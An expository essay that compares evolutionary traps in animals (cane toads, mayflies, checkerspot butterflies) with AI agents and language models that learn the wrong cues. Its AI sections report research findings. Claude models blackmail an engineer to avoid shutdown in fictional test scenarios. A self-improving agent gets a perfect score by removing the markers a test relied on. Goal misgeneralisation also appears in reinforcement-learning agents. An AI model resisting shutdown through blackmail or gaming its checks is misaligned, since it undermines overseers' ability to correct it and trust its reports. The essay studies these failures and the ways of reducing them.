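The coronatine experiments suggest that a fake cue is hardest to escape when any change that blocks it also blocks the genuine cue. A moth that evolved to ignore the odours of a trap crop might also fail to find maize, whereas it could more easily learn or evolve to avoid a lure with its own distinctive smell. Eradication prevents resistance from spreading because no resistant animals remain to breed.

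### When the source of the cue adapts

A plant that evolves to recognise a bacterial imitation of its hormone may not keep that advantage, because its success favours bacteria with a better imitation. In signal detection theory, this means the plant's discriminability can fall again even if the plant does not change. Mayflies that mistake asphalt for water are in a different position, because asphalt does not evolve in response to them. Any females that can tell the two apart leave more offspring, and they keep this advantage as long as the roads stay the same.

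Some *P. syringae* strains can also produce the same response by injecting a protein called HopX1 into plant cells (Gimenez-Ibanez, Boter and colleagues, 2014, *The Bacterial Effector HopX1 Targets JAZ Transcriptional Repressors to Activate Jasmonate Signaling*). HopX1 directly causes the destruction of the JAZ repressors and, according to Geng and colleagues, does not need the COI1 receptor to do so. When researchers gave HopX1 to mutant bacteria without coronatine, it restored their ability to cause disease. A plant with the improved receptor would presumably still be vulnerable to HopX1.

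Manipulators depend on their victims' response. As fake cues become more common, victims benefit less from responding, and if plants stopped responding to coronatine, making it would bring the bacteria little benefit. Fake cues should therefore work best while they are fairly rare. Roads are not limited in this way, because people can keep building them beside rivers whether or not any mayflies are left. Pest controllers are an exception among manipulators, since they want the population to collapse and can change a lure within a season instead of waiting for a mutation.

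It is uncertain how far plants and coronatine have evolved in response to each other. The position in the receptor that Zhang and colleagues (2015) altered varies more between plant species than most of the binding site, and one moss already has valine there. But Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in the plants' own hormones rather than to a history of attacks by bacteria.

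## Cane toads and a butterfly: learning and evolution as ways out

An animal can escape an evolutionary trap by learning to respond differently, or its descendants can escape by evolving, but neither is certain to work. Many Australian predators die from their first bite of a cane toad, before they can learn from it, and evolution led a population of Nevada butterflies into a trap.

### Why the first toad kills

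In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to control beetles in sugar cane. Ward-Fear and Shine (2024) explain in *We can't eradicate deadly cane toads* that the toads failed to control the beetles and spread westwards at an ever-increasing pace. They now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

A cane toad looks like food to a predator that eats frogs. In Australia, a froglike appearance used to be a reliable enough cue for food, but cane toads contain powerful heart poisons that differ greatly from the toxins of native frogs. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with toads and die within minutes of trying to eat one, according to Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles have fallen by more than 70%. In Kakadu National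 Park, several populations of the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial carnivore, died out soon after the toads arrived.

The order in which predators meet the toads makes this worse. A small toad contains only enough poison to make a large predator ill, but very large toads dominate the front of the invasion, so the first toad that a big lizard catches is likely to kill it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* classes this as a trap with a single opportunity to respond, in which individuals cannot learn.

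### Teaching quolls with small toads

Many animals avoid a food that has once made them ill, a response called conditioned taste aversion. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, used it to train quolls before they met a dangerous toad. They gave 31 captive-raised young quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams and laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Another 31 received no toad. The researchers then fitted all 62 with radio collars and released them at five sites where toads already lived.

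Within hours, researchers saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, convulse and die. Toads killed at least seven quolls in total, five of them untrained males. The trained quolls came across about as many toads as the untrained ones, so fewer encounters do not explain their survival.

The estimated chance of surviving from one day to the next was 0.94 for trained females and 0.84 for untrained females, and 0.88 for trained males and 0.58 for untrained males. At these rates, fewer than 1% of untrained males would survive ten days, yet the researchers recorded only 13 deaths among all 62 quolls. Some quolls left the area or lost their collars, and the method could not fully distinguish these cases from deaths. The rates are therefore better evidence that training helped than of how many quolls died. The researchers followed each quoll for only about a week on average, so the trial shows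 little about how long the aversion lasts.

### Sausages and live toads for lizards

Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards*, compared two ways of training yellow-spotted monitors to avoid cane toads. In the first trial, eight captured lizards ate a sausage made of toad flesh and a nausea-inducing chemical, while eight others ate chicken. Two days later, the trained lizards showed far less interest in a live toad in a mesh container. But the training made no detectable difference after the lizards were released. Toads killed seven of the 16 within 60 days, and the lizards that had shown the least interest in the caged toad survived no longer than the others.

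In the second trial, the researchers offered small live toads to foraging wild lizards. Only one of 31 untrained lizards survived for more than 110 days, compared with nine of 16 trained ones. One trained lizard was still alive after 482 days.

Ward-Fear and colleagues conclude that live toads teach lizards better than sausages do. This is plausible, because monitors respond to the movement of their prey as well as its smell, and a sausage does not move. But the trials also differed in site, and the lizards were held in captivity only in the first. With eight lizards in each group, the first trial may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

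Both trials show why researchers need to measure survival as well as behaviour, since a predator that ignores a caged toad may still eat a wild one a month later.

### Releasing toads ahead of the invasion

Rangers cannot give a small toad to every lizard in north-western Australia, so Ward-Fear, Bunuba Rangers and colleagues (2024), in *Teacher toads*, tested a method that could work across a whole landscape. Cane toads usually invade an area as adults and only then begin to breed. The team reversed this order by releasing young toads where adults were about to arrive. According to Scientific American, the trial covered seven areas, and the team released about 200,000 eggs, tadpoles and young toads at three of them.

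Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues describe the lizard training as successful. The trial is much closer to real conservation work than the earlier ones, but the strength of its evidence depends on the number of areas, not the number of toads. Comparing three areas with four can reveal a large effect, though local differences in food or fire could distort its measured size.

Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues used a different method for crocodiles, which they could reach along rivers. They hung 2,395 toad carcasses over the water in four gorge systems, after removing the most poisonous parts and adding a chemical that causes nausea. Over five days, the crocodiles took fewer and fewer toads but continued to take chicken, so they had not lost their appetite. When live toads invaded, many crocodiles died at a site without baits, but not at the baited sites nearby. Having only one unbaited site weakens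 the comparison, but the researchers expected heavy losses and thought it unethical to leave more crocodiles untrained.

A trained aversion does not pass from parents to offspring. Where crocodiles could move in from elsewhere, baiting in successive years continued to improve survival. Training may become less necessary once toads breed locally, because young predators can then learn from encounters with young toads.

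### Have predators evolved to avoid toads?

Some predators live alongside cane toads. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* reports that lace monitors, another large lizard, are common at some sites where toads have lived for decades, although lace monitor numbers reportedly fall in newly invaded areas. But yellow-spotted monitors remain rare wherever there are toads. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* tested both species' aversion to toads at 41 sites and includes a photograph of a yellow-spotted monitor carrying off a road-killed toad in Queensland.

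Crocodiles that live with toads also treat them differently. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* describes an experiment in which crocodiles at sites without toads took 262 toad baits and 290 chicken baits. Crocodiles at a site with toads took 5 toad baits and 19 chicken baits. Videos showed some of these crocodiles inspecting or seizing a toad and then rejecting it.

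Such a difference is not enough to show evolution. The surviving crocodiles may have learned to avoid toads after eating a small one, or the toads may have killed the crocodiles most willing to eat them. Those deaths would lead to evolution only if wariness is inherited. Researchers could test whether it is by hatching eggs from both populations in captivity and offering toad baits to the hatchlings before they have encountered toads.

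Quolls vary in how they respond to toads, and evolution would require such variation. When O'Donnell and colleagues showed untrained quolls a live toad behind mesh, four males attacked it, five sniffed it and turned away, and no females attacked. If part of this variation is inherited, selection should strongly favour the more cautious quolls. Quolls can breed before they are a year old, so the population could change quickly. But as in models of evolutionary rescue, it would have to change before too few animals were left, and several quoll populations disappeared soon after the toads arrived.

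### What an animal needs in order to learn

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four stages. The animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its behaviour. Learning therefore depends on several conditions, and a trap can persist if any of them is not met.

The animal must first perceive the cue. Fathead minnows in murky water, for example, cannot see new predators well enough to learn to respond to them. The animal must also survive its response, and the untrained quolls often did not.

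The outcome must then follow soon enough for the animal to connect it with its own behavior. A frog usually leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so she does not find out if the pond dries up and her tadpoles die. The mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt have the same problem. An outcome can also come too quickly, as when a train reaches an animal before the animal has time to react.

Finally, the animal must have another chance to choose, and sometimes it must also try an option it has been avoiding. Suppose a familiar food provides 5 units of energy a day. An unfamiliar food has a 30% chance of being a kind that always provides 8 units a day and a 70% chance of being a kind that always provides only 1. Its average is 3.1, so an animal with one day left should eat the familiar food. But an animal with 20 days left should try the new one. It loses 1.9 units on average on the first day, but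 has a 30% chance of gaining 3 extra units on each of the other 19 days, an average gain of 17.1. But if the first taste also had a one-in-seven chance of killing the animal, it should never try the new food.

Long-lived animals should sample more, and animals that evolved among poisonous prey may avoid a new food that is harmless. Past experience can also make animals slow to give up on a bad option, because if a food has always varied in quality but been good on average, a run of bad meals looks like bad luck.

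Training with small toads meets these conditions well. The predator can recognise a toad, survives the meal, and soon feels ill. Animals also learn unusually quickly to avoid foods that make them ill, because this ability has long protected them from poison. The predator must still apply what it learned from small toads to large ones, as northern quolls do.

Learning can also lead animals into traps. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. Each meal rewards the adult immediately, so it has little reason to stop following the boats.

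### Fish that spit out plastic

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?*, studied how young goldfish, largemouth bass and bighead carp respond to small pieces of plastic. Plastic can look or smell like food, and the fish differed in which of these cues attracted them. Bass spent longer near plastic that was brown, like their usual food, than near other colours. Carp spent longer near plastic that smelled of alanine, an amino acid that stimulates feeding. Goldfish preferred plastic without the smell.

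Goldfish and bass repeatedly took plastic pellets into their mouths and spat them out. Goldfish held the softest pellets, which were about as hard as wet food, longer than smooth, hard ones. Over an 11-minute test, both species took in fewer pellets and held them for less time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the fish were quickly learning that plastic is not food.

The goldfish and bass met the conditions for learning. They could feel the pellets' texture immediately, they survived, and they had many chances to try again. But they may also have lost interest temporarily. The researchers did not retest the fish later to see whether they remembered, and there was no real food among the plastic. In a river, where some similar-looking particles are edible, a fish would have more reason to keep sampling.

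The fish could also learn only from effects they felt. A fish can tell at once that a hard pellet is poor food, but any harm from swallowed plastic comes much later and has no obvious link to a particular mouthful. Carp have even less chance to learn because they filter small particles from the water. All ten carp that the researchers scanned had plastic near their gills.

Competition may make fish slower to reject plastic. Goldfish and bass held pellets longer in larger groups, perhaps because a fish that drops a possible meal may lose it to a neighbour. But hungrier fish spat the pellets out sooner, which does not support the idea that hunger makes fish less careful. The study measured behaviour, not survival or reproduction, so it does not show how much harm the plastic does.

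### Habits that stop an animal from learning

Even an animal that can learn may have stopped doing so. In *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2026) modelled an animal that chooses among eight food sources while predators are about. Exploring takes attention that the animal could use to watch for predators. Over 1,000 rounds of foraging, an animal that never stopped exploring would have a 62% chance of survival, compared with 85% for one that foraged entirely by habit.

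The animal begins with a high estimate of every food source, which encourages it to try them all. After each meal it updates its estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

In one simulation, the learning rate evolved to 0.90 and the starting estimate to 9.36. A meal worth 2 units would therefore reduce the estimate for that source to about 2.7, and the animal would try another. After choosing the same source about six times in a row, the animal forms a habit. It then keeps using that source, stops updating its estimates and watches for predators instead.

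This works very well when animals notice that the environment has changed. In the main simulations, the food sources changed halfway through life, and a reliable cue prompted the animals to explore again. Their survival was about 84%, close to the maximum, and they usually found one of the best sources. Leimar and colleagues also tested animals that broke a habit after a run of poor meals. This also worked, but less well when rewards varied a lot by chance.

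The model was mainly meant to explain why habits evolve, but it also suggests how a habit could become a trap. If a food source deteriorates without an obvious cue, an animal with a habit does not compare it with the alternatives. The animal could survive the experience and learn from it, but escaping the trap also requires sampling the options again, which it no longer does. In the model, habits were less likely to evolve if the environment changed often and exploring did not increase the danger from predators. Animals from stable places may therefore be the most likely to persist with an outdated habit.

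### How a butterfly evolved into a trap

A population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow in Carson City, Nevada, adapted quickly to a change made by people, and this adaptation led to its extinction. The butterflies produce one generation a year and traditionally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small native annual. Cattle ranching had brought in ribwort plantain, a European plant. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, followed these events over more than 30 years.

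*Collinsia* dries up early in the summer. A female that spends longer feeding as a caterpillar can lay more eggs, but she lays them later, so more of her young starve when the plant dies. Plantain stays green for much longer, which removes this trade-off. The researchers placed groups of eggs or newly hatched caterpillars on both plants and recorded how many groups survived. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but more of them survived.

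| Year | Period measured | Groups surviving on *Collinsia* | Groups surviving on plantain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Egg to second caterpillar stage | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | Egg to second caterpillar stage | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | First ten days after hatching | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | Egg to second caterpillar stage | 29% | 80% |

The butterflies could benefit from plantain without evolving first. Caterpillars from places without plantain survived on it just as well as the local ones. No females from those places preferred plantain, but about 20% accepted both plants equally.

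Natural selection then changed the preference. About 7% of females at the meadow preferred plantain in 1982, and about half did by 1990. In 2005 and 2007, every female tested preferred it. Laboratory-raised offspring of butterflies caught in 1990 had a stronger preference for plantain than the offspring of those caught in 1983, although both groups had grown up on *Collinsia*, so the change was inherited.

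In 1993, Singer, Parmesan and a colleague warned that such butterflies could come to depend on a human practice that might end faster than they could adapt. In late 2005, the meadow changed hands and the cattle left. By March 2007, tall grass surrounded 96% of the plantains, up from less than 10% in 2005. These butterflies need warmth to develop, and researchers later found that egg sites on plantains in the open were about 13°C warmer than the air, while those in tall grass were only 6°C warmer. Researchers found 38 groups of eggs or caterpillars in 2007, all on plantain, but none in 2008 or in three later searches.

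Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, date the change in land use to 2008, but the plant counts from 2007 support the earlier date. The cause of the extinction is well supported but not proven. Singer and Parmesan inferred it from the loss of warm sites and from similar declines in other butterflies. They measured the temperatures in 2015 and had no second meadow where the cattle stayed to compare with the first.

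*Collinsia* was still available. It grew mostly in dry sagebrush around the meadow, where the cattle's departure made little difference, and tall grass surrounded only about 10% of the plants in 2007. Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if some females had kept using *Collinsia*. But the shift to plantain may have saved the butterflies earlier, because the few survivors of an exceptionally cold January in 1988 were in a small sheltered area without *Collinsia*.

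### Does it fit the definition of a trap?

Singer and Parmesan argue that this case fits no earlier definition of an ecological or evolutionary trap. In the usual account, a new resource harms animals from the start, and evolution should help them avoid or cope with it. Plantain, however, was the better choice from the start, and the butterflies evolved to depend on it. The harm came only when people removed the conditions that made it a good choice.

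They are right that the trap formed in an unusual way. But once the grass had grown, the outcome fits the broad definition of an evolutionary trap, because *Collinsia* was still available and had probably become the better choice. The case is new in that the preference for plantain had evolved within about 25 years, in response to an earlier change people had made. The seed beetle experiment suggested a similar danger for populations that have long relied on a good cue.

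Evolution could not reverse the preference for plantain in time. That preference had taken more than 20 generations to spread to every female tested, but the butterflies disappeared within three years of the cattle's departure. In 2008, just after the butterflies died out, the grass began to thin and more than 80% of plantains were in the open again, which made the meadow suitable for plantain-feeding butterflies.

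### What the recolonisation shows

Butterflies returned in 2013 or 2014. A thorough search in 2014 found nine groups of caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. Singer and Parmesan had gone there only to confirm the extinction. The nearest known population was almost 38 kilometres away, while a related checkerspot had spread no more than 4.5 kilometres in ten years. A fire in 2012 probably explains the return. After it, *Collinsia* plants near that population grew larger and lived longer, and the butterflies there became much more numerous.

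The return shows that the meadow could support butterflies that used the old plant. It also supports the idea that the previous population's inherited preference was part of the problem, although conditions differed between 2007 and 2014. The returning butterflies were newcomers, as the previous population's lineage had probably died out. Plantain was still growing in the meadow, mostly in the open, so the newcomers could evolve the same dependence.

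### A Californian population that adapted too little

At Rabbit Meadow in California, Edith's checkerspots also moved to a new plant after people changed the landscape, but there they did not adapt enough. The butterflies used *Pedicularis*, a long-lived plant, until loggers began clearing parts of the forest around 1967 (Singer and Parmesan, 2019). Logging killed the *Pedicularis* in the clearings, and the fires that followed made the local *Collinsia* live longer. Butterflies began to lay on *Collinsia*, where more of their young survived than on *Pedicularis* in the uncut forest.

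The butterflies continued to behave as though they were using *Pedicularis*. They laid about 50 eggs at a time, whereas populations adapted to *Collinsia* lay five to seven, and they preferred ageing *Collinsia* plants that would soon die. These mistakes mattered less while *Collinsia* lived unusually long. As the effects of the fires faded, the share of caterpillar groups that died because their plant died rose from about 12% in the mid-1980s to 61% in 2002 and 2003. By then, the butterflies had abandoned the clearings.

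The researchers tested whether the plant or the butterflies' behaviour caused the poor survival on *Collinsia*. They brought in butterflies from a population 60 kilometres away that was adapted to *Collinsia*, and let them and the local butterflies lay eggs at Rabbit Meadow. The young of the imported butterflies survived best, on the same *Collinsia* where the young of local butterflies did worst. The clearings were still the best place to lay eggs, but only for females that chose younger plants.

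## AI agents that learned the wrong cue in training

The butterflies at Rabbit Meadow kept laying eggs in a way that suited a different plant. AI agents can also keep following a rule that worked only in the environment where they learned it. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a program scores the results with a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. If two cues always occur together in training, the agent gets the same reward whichever one it follows.

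### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only reward. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

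To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic had learned a different wrong cue from the part that chooses actions, although both were trained on the same levels.

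The success rate understates this problem, because an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. They also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always near the upper right corner. A little variety helped less here, as the agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

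### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. It follows a distribution shift, in which the situations a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. This is a separate problem from a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun, the reward was correct because the agent gained points only for the coin, but "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level.

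The right-hand end of the level was a perfectly reliable cue to the coin's location until the researchers moved the coin. The mayflies' rule failed in much the same way when people built roads.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) speak of goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes agents that can no longer do anything useful. This condition brings the idea even closer to an evolutionary trap, in which a better alternative must be available.

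Their main example shows both kinds of failure. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training an expert partner visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept losing points, scoring worse than if it had done nothing. The juvenile damselfish that followed adults onto dead coral may have made a similar mistake.

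The agent could observe that it was losing points, but rewards change an agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) only during training. After that, an agent can correct itself only by adapting to its current input, and this one did not. Selection can act against an animal's response to a trap because the response makes the animal less likely to survive or reproduce. An agent in use bears no such loss, so its developers have to measure the harm by comparing its behavior with what they wanted.

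An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents collected apples for points and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Training in 100-step episodes solved the problem because these included times without monsters.

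### Which cue does the agent learn?

If two cues fit the reward equally well in training, the reward alone doesn't determine which one an agent learns to follow. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour cues that are easier to learn or that occur more often than the reward. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

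Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Neither result is a general rule, because which feature stands out depends on the objects and on the agent's network.

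The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. They also built a model, partly inspired by psychologists' theories of how animals learn associations, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Its predictions were good but imperfect, and the experiment covered only small mazes and one type of network, with a single training run for each agent. Still, the results suggest that developers may eventually be able to predict which wrong cues an agent will learn.

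### Training where the agent does worst

Developers can avoid the problem by including situations that separate the cues, but they may not know which situations these are. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find them automatically. It relies on regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − return the agent achieves

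An agent's return is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return, and the same kind of comparison defines a trap. In minimax regret training, an adversary in effect searches for traps by choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it.

Ordinary training maximises average return, which can hide rare failures. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in those levels, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training accepts any result within 0.02 of the best, it may accept this mouse. But an adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret (how far its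 return falls below the best possible) might be 0.9.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for average return can produce an agent that follows the wrong cue if the levels that separate the cues are rare enough. They also prove that if minimax regret training gets within a small margin of its ideal result, the agent's average return in use will be within the same margin of the best possible, whatever mix of the available levels it meets. The proof assumes that developers can train the agent on the levels that separate the cues and that the reward is correct there.

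They then tested several training methods in three maze games, varying the share of levels that separated the cues. Ordinary training failed until this share reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best method, which made small edits to difficult levels and calculated regret exactly, was robust in every game, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the cues.

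Agents still failed when the adversary could not find levels that revealed the wrong cue. Some methods only replay levels that have already come up, so they can't help if no such level ever appears. Methods that edit levels can create one, but only if they make the right kind of change.

Estimates of regret can also be wrong. The exact calculation requires a program that already solves each level, so the researchers also tried a practical estimate based on the best return the agent had achieved on that level. This worked badly in a game with keys and chests, where training levels usually had few keys and many chests. In the revealing levels, chests were scarce, so the agent rarely did well by chance. Its best return was therefore below what was possible, and the estimate understated its regret. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

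### Teaching a language model why

Language models, which learn from text and are then trained further to be useful assistants, can also learn the wrong cues. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had evidently become a cue to contradict the user.

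Correcting such behaviour in one test may not correct it elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios. In each scenario, a model working as an agent can achieve its goal by unethical means. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

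| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on scenarios similar to a test improved its performance on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise users who faced a dilemma themselves worked as well with far less text, even though it looked much less like the test. After this advice training, the model also did better in a broader audit.

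Toad sausages similarly helped lizards pass a test but not survive in the wild. Training a model on its own test is arguably worse, because it also removes a warning sign. After training on scenarios similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

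Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tool use. In the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the name may have become a cue for good behaviour.

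The researchers therefore tried to change the model's predictions about how AI characters behave. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

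The researchers conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing it good behaviour alone. The results fit this, but the reasons may not explain all of the improvement. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, and that step may have improved the answers in several ways. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

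### Searching faster for the wrong target

So far, the training signal has been mostly sound, but it can also be wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model of evolution to work out what happens when an agent improves itself towards the wrong target.

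In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation. Individuals choose one of two actions before they know the state, and only those whose action suits it reproduce. Let *p* be the probability of the first state and *f* the share of a lineage that chooses the matching action. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time it was wrong. Long-term growth is highest when *f* = *p*, and any other behaviour loses

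*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

per generation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, the loss is about 0.53 nats, the units of the natural logarithm. The lineage's typical growth factor is then only 59% of the best possible.

An agent in the model can search for better behaviour by creating several variants of itself in each generation. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to a target, and learning then moves that variant even closer. The search is very fast when the target is right. In one simulation, natural selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the lost growth, while an agent that tried one variant per generation took about six.

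Learning at the same speed does harm when the target is wrong. Suppose *p* is 0.8, the evaluator's target is 0.3, and the agent starts at 0.5, where it loses 0.19 nats. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and a variant can close up to half. The table gives typical results after five generations, calculated from Lo and Zhao's formulas.

| Variants per generation | Behaviour (*f*) | Growth lost per generation |
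|---|---|---|
| None, learning only | 0.42 | 0.31 nats |
| One | 0.33 | 0.48 nats |
| Very many | 0.30 | 0.53 nats |

The evaluator would record steady improvement in all three cases, with the largest gains where the agent searched most. Lo and Zhao cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent was tested for falsely reporting that it had used tools, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

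Natural selection can correct the error in the model only if some lineage already behaves correctly, because selection depends on actual reproduction and not on the evaluator. If one individual in 10,000 belongs to such a lineage and the rest have settled at the wrong target of 0.3, the correct lineage gains 0.53 nats on the others in an average generation and would make up half the population after about 17 generations. If the wrong target were 0.7, the advantage would be only 0.026 nats, and reaching half would take about 360 generations. Smaller errors therefore do less harm per generation but last much longer.

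The model describes a faulty evaluator, which is a different problem from the one in the coin experiment. It also assumes that real outcomes determine which lineages grow. This assumption fails if AI developers choose which AI models to keep using the same flawed test that guided the search, so Lo and Zhao call for independent evaluation.

### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Developers choose the environment in which an agent learns, so they can include cases where a cue is misleading. Langosco and colleagues, for example, could move the coin in 2% of levels. No one could have prepared mayflies for asphalt by exposing their ancestors to a few roads.

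Developers can also find the causes of failures. Murray and colleagues built one tool that searches for prompts that produce a given kind of mistake and another that looks for the cause in the training data. They tried the second tool on Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its training data, and could often trace a mistake to a simple pattern in that data. They also changed the data to test whether such patterns caused the mistakes. Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models, because companies usually disclose little about their training data.

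Developers can retrain a model before they release it or replace it afterwards, whereas the butterflies of Schneider's Meadow died out before their preference could change back. Kutasov and colleagues could propose a cause for the blackmail, test it, try several remedies and apply the best ones to later models.

These advantages depend on someone noticing the failure. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release can't reveal every way a model may fail, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) states that no robust technique yet ensures that what a language model learns in training will carry over as intended.

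Earlier training also affects what agents learn when they are retrained. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents kept preferences from the first round of training after the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to find a red cross and then a black cross may keep looking for crosses and learn little about black. A developer who wants to replace a wrong cue may therefore need training examples in which following the old cue fails.

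## Language models that adapt to misleading prompts

A language model can change its behaviour without being retrained. Its weights stay fixed, but its answers depend on the prompt, which is the text it has just received. This is in-context adaptation, which most papers call in-context learning. It lets one model take on many different tasks, but it also lets misleading text change the model's answers.

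### How examples in a prompt change the answer

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested models on short prompts made of invented words. In one prompt, the first four lines each introduce an ending, and the next three combine them:

- small dap = dap-il
- big trum = trum-or
- one fen = fen-um
- many pab = pab-nak
- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
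- big one zud = zud-or-um

The model then has to complete "big many wug", and the right answer is wug-or-nak. No model could have memorised this answer, because the researchers drew new words and endings for every prompt. The model has to find the endings for "big" and "many" in the earlier lines and join them. It does this through attention, the part of its calculation that lets one word draw on the words before it. If the next prompt swapped the endings for "one" and "many", the model should answer wug-or-um without any change to its weights.

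The prompt also contains a misleading cue. The line most like the question is "big one zud", and a model that copies its endings will answer wug-or-um. Six of the 17 models strongly preferred this answer, eight strongly preferred the right one, and three were in between. Model size does not explain the difference, since a Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied the endings while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

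Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. They blocked its attention to one piece of the prompt at a time to find out which piece most influenced its answer. Early in training, the ending in the closest example had the most influence. The word "many" in the question, which was the correct cue, overtook it after between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. But the model did not choose the right answer more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

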